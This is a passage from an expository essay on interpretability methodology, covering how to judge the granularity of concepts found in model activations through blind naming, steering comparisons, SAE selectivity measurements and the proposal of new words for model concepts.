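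The study gives reasonable evidence that AlphaZero's activations contain useful information that human chess concepts don't capture. It gives much less evidence about where one concept ends and another begins. The researchers admit that it isn't clear what a concept's example positions have in common, or why they form one concept. Each direction could mix several ideas, and the grandmasters might still have learned from it.

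### Blind naming

A taxonomy can also enter at the end, when somebody names the units. A language model asked to name a group of texts will nearly always produce a plausible name, and readers who have seen the name will tend to think the texts fit it. In blind naming, people see the evidence for a unit but not its assigned name, and write their own. Venhoff and colleagues had one annotator do this for their reasoning latents.

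Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, used more people. They had built a library of over 33,000 concepts from a large body of text, with a language model supplying the names, in order to train another model to compute with those concepts. To test the names, they ranked words by

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

which is how many times more common word w is in passages about concept c than in text generally. Nine annotators saw only the highest-ranking words for each of 100 concepts. They named each list and rated from 1 to 5 whether its words formed a recognisable concept. They gave a 4 or 5 in 55% of cases, and a 1 or 2 in 17%.

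For 34 of these concepts, eight annotators then rated how well several candidate names fitted the words. They didn't know where the names came from and never rated their own.

| Source of the name | Average rating (1–5) |
|---|---|
| The language model | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the taxonomy | 2.08 |

This is good evidence that most of the names tested weren't inventions. If the language model had been giving fluent names to meaningless lists, its names should not have beaten names that people had written independently. But the test used groups of passages, not units found in a model's activations.

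Blind naming also doesn't establish the right level of detail. The wrong candidates named different concepts, and none was a deliberately broader or narrower name for the same one. The test can show that "fury" fits a list better than "boredom" does, but not that it fits better than "anger" or "unpleasant feeling". Adding such names to the candidates would let blind naming test granularity, though it would still favour units that English already has a word for.

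### What steering can settle

Steering supports only a limited conclusion, although it seems to avoid these problems because the model's behaviour either changes or doesn't. Joshi and colleagues use the example of refusing harmful requests. If changing certain activations makes a model refuse more often, then intervening on them affects refusal under the conditions tested, but this doesn't necessarily mean the researcher has found the model's refusal mechanism. Several hypotheses may predict the same result, and Joshi and colleagues call such a set an equivalence class.

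A coarse division and a fine one can easily belong to the same class. The emotion vectors that changed Claude's preferences, for instance, may have worked through a single direction from unpleasant to pleasant.

To choose between two levels of detail, a researcher has to steer at both and compare the results. The table gives invented changes, in percentage points, after adding three vectors at equal strength.

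| Vector added | Replies containing an insult | Replies that end the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| "Unpleasant" | +15 | +15 |
| "Fury" | +29 | +2 |
| "Boredom" | +1 | +28 |

Someone who knew only the effect of "unpleasant" would predict the same changes for "fury" and "boredom" and be badly wrong, so the finer division describes this model better. The coarse division would have been enough if each feeling had produced changes of about 15 points in both columns. The same comparison can be made one level down, for instance between fury at a person and fury at a machine.

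As a baseline, the researcher splits the unpleasant sentences into two random halves and builds a vector from each. If these two vectors differ in their effects as much as the "fury" and "boredom" vectors do, the finer categories have added nothing. The researcher should also measure the effects on prompts not used to build the vectors.

Simon and Zou ran a small experiment of roughly this kind. Some of their latents respond to the amino acid glycine wherever it occurs, and others only where it recurs at every third position, as it does in collagen. They strengthened latents at a single glycine and checked the model's prediction for a hidden position three places later. The latents for repeating glycine made glycine more likely there, while the general ones affected only the position where the researchers strengthened them. The model's predictions therefore depend on the distinction between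 glycine and repeating glycine, at least in the simple sequences they tried.

Side effects make such comparisons harder. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences that varied in four known ways: tense, active or passive voice, sentiment and subject area. They trained SAEs on two language models' activations for these sentences. Most latents predicted only one of the four concepts, which would usually count as a success. The team then steered with the best latent for each value of a concept, such as "past tense", and calculated

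selectivity = size of the change in the target / total size of the changes in other concepts

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the language model, the type of SAE and how strongly the concepts were correlated in its training data. A score below 1 means the unintended changes added up to more than the intended one. That total covers up to nine other values, so a typical side effect was still smaller than the intended change.

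The latents did not interfere with each other: steering with two at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. But each latent still affected several concepts. Looking for interactions between latents would not have revealed this problem, so Mueller and colleagues had to measure the effects on other concepts directly.

Their results may overstate what happens in ordinary use. They set each latent to five times its highest recorded activity, and they measured most effects with probes on the model's last layer instead of reading what it wrote. But they could detect side effects only among the four concepts they had labelled. A comparison of "fury" with "unpleasant" should therefore also track concepts outside the list of emotions. If adding "fury" also makes replies shorter and more informal, the extra insults may come from the informality.

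### New words for a model's concepts

Researchers eventually describe the results of all these tests in existing words. Schut and colleagues point out that any description of a new concept will resemble old ones, because words are tied to ideas people already have. They avoided the problem by teaching the concepts with puzzles. In 2025, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed creating new words for concepts that existing words don't capture. Joshi and colleagues expect that interpretability may reveal structure that people have no words for.

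New words could help with granularity in particular. English has "unpleasant" and "fury", but a model might use a category narrower than "unpleasant" and broader than "fury", or one that combines part of fury with part of excitement. Researchers who can only choose from existing words will label such a category with the closest word. A new word could match the category's actual boundaries, and researchers could explain it with examples instead of a definition.

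The main objection is that people still decide which new words to keep. A word is useful to people only if they can learn when it applies, so researchers will tend to keep the words that annotators learn and drop the rest. The vocabulary is then limited by what people can learn instead of by an existing list, and that limit may be tight. In a study of 125 people by Ramaswamy and colleagues, participants recognised 72% of the relevant concepts in a picture when they had eight to consider, but 57% when they had 32, and most preferred no more than 32. Those were familiar concepts with ordinary names, and an SAE can have tens of thousands of latents.

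Researchers could test new words on another model first, as the chess study tested directions on a weaker version of AlphaZero before showing them to grandmasters. A word would pass if learning it helped the second model predict what the first one does. This would identify concepts that are real but hard for people to learn. Researchers would still need to test the words on people, because a word that only models can use does not help a person understand the network.
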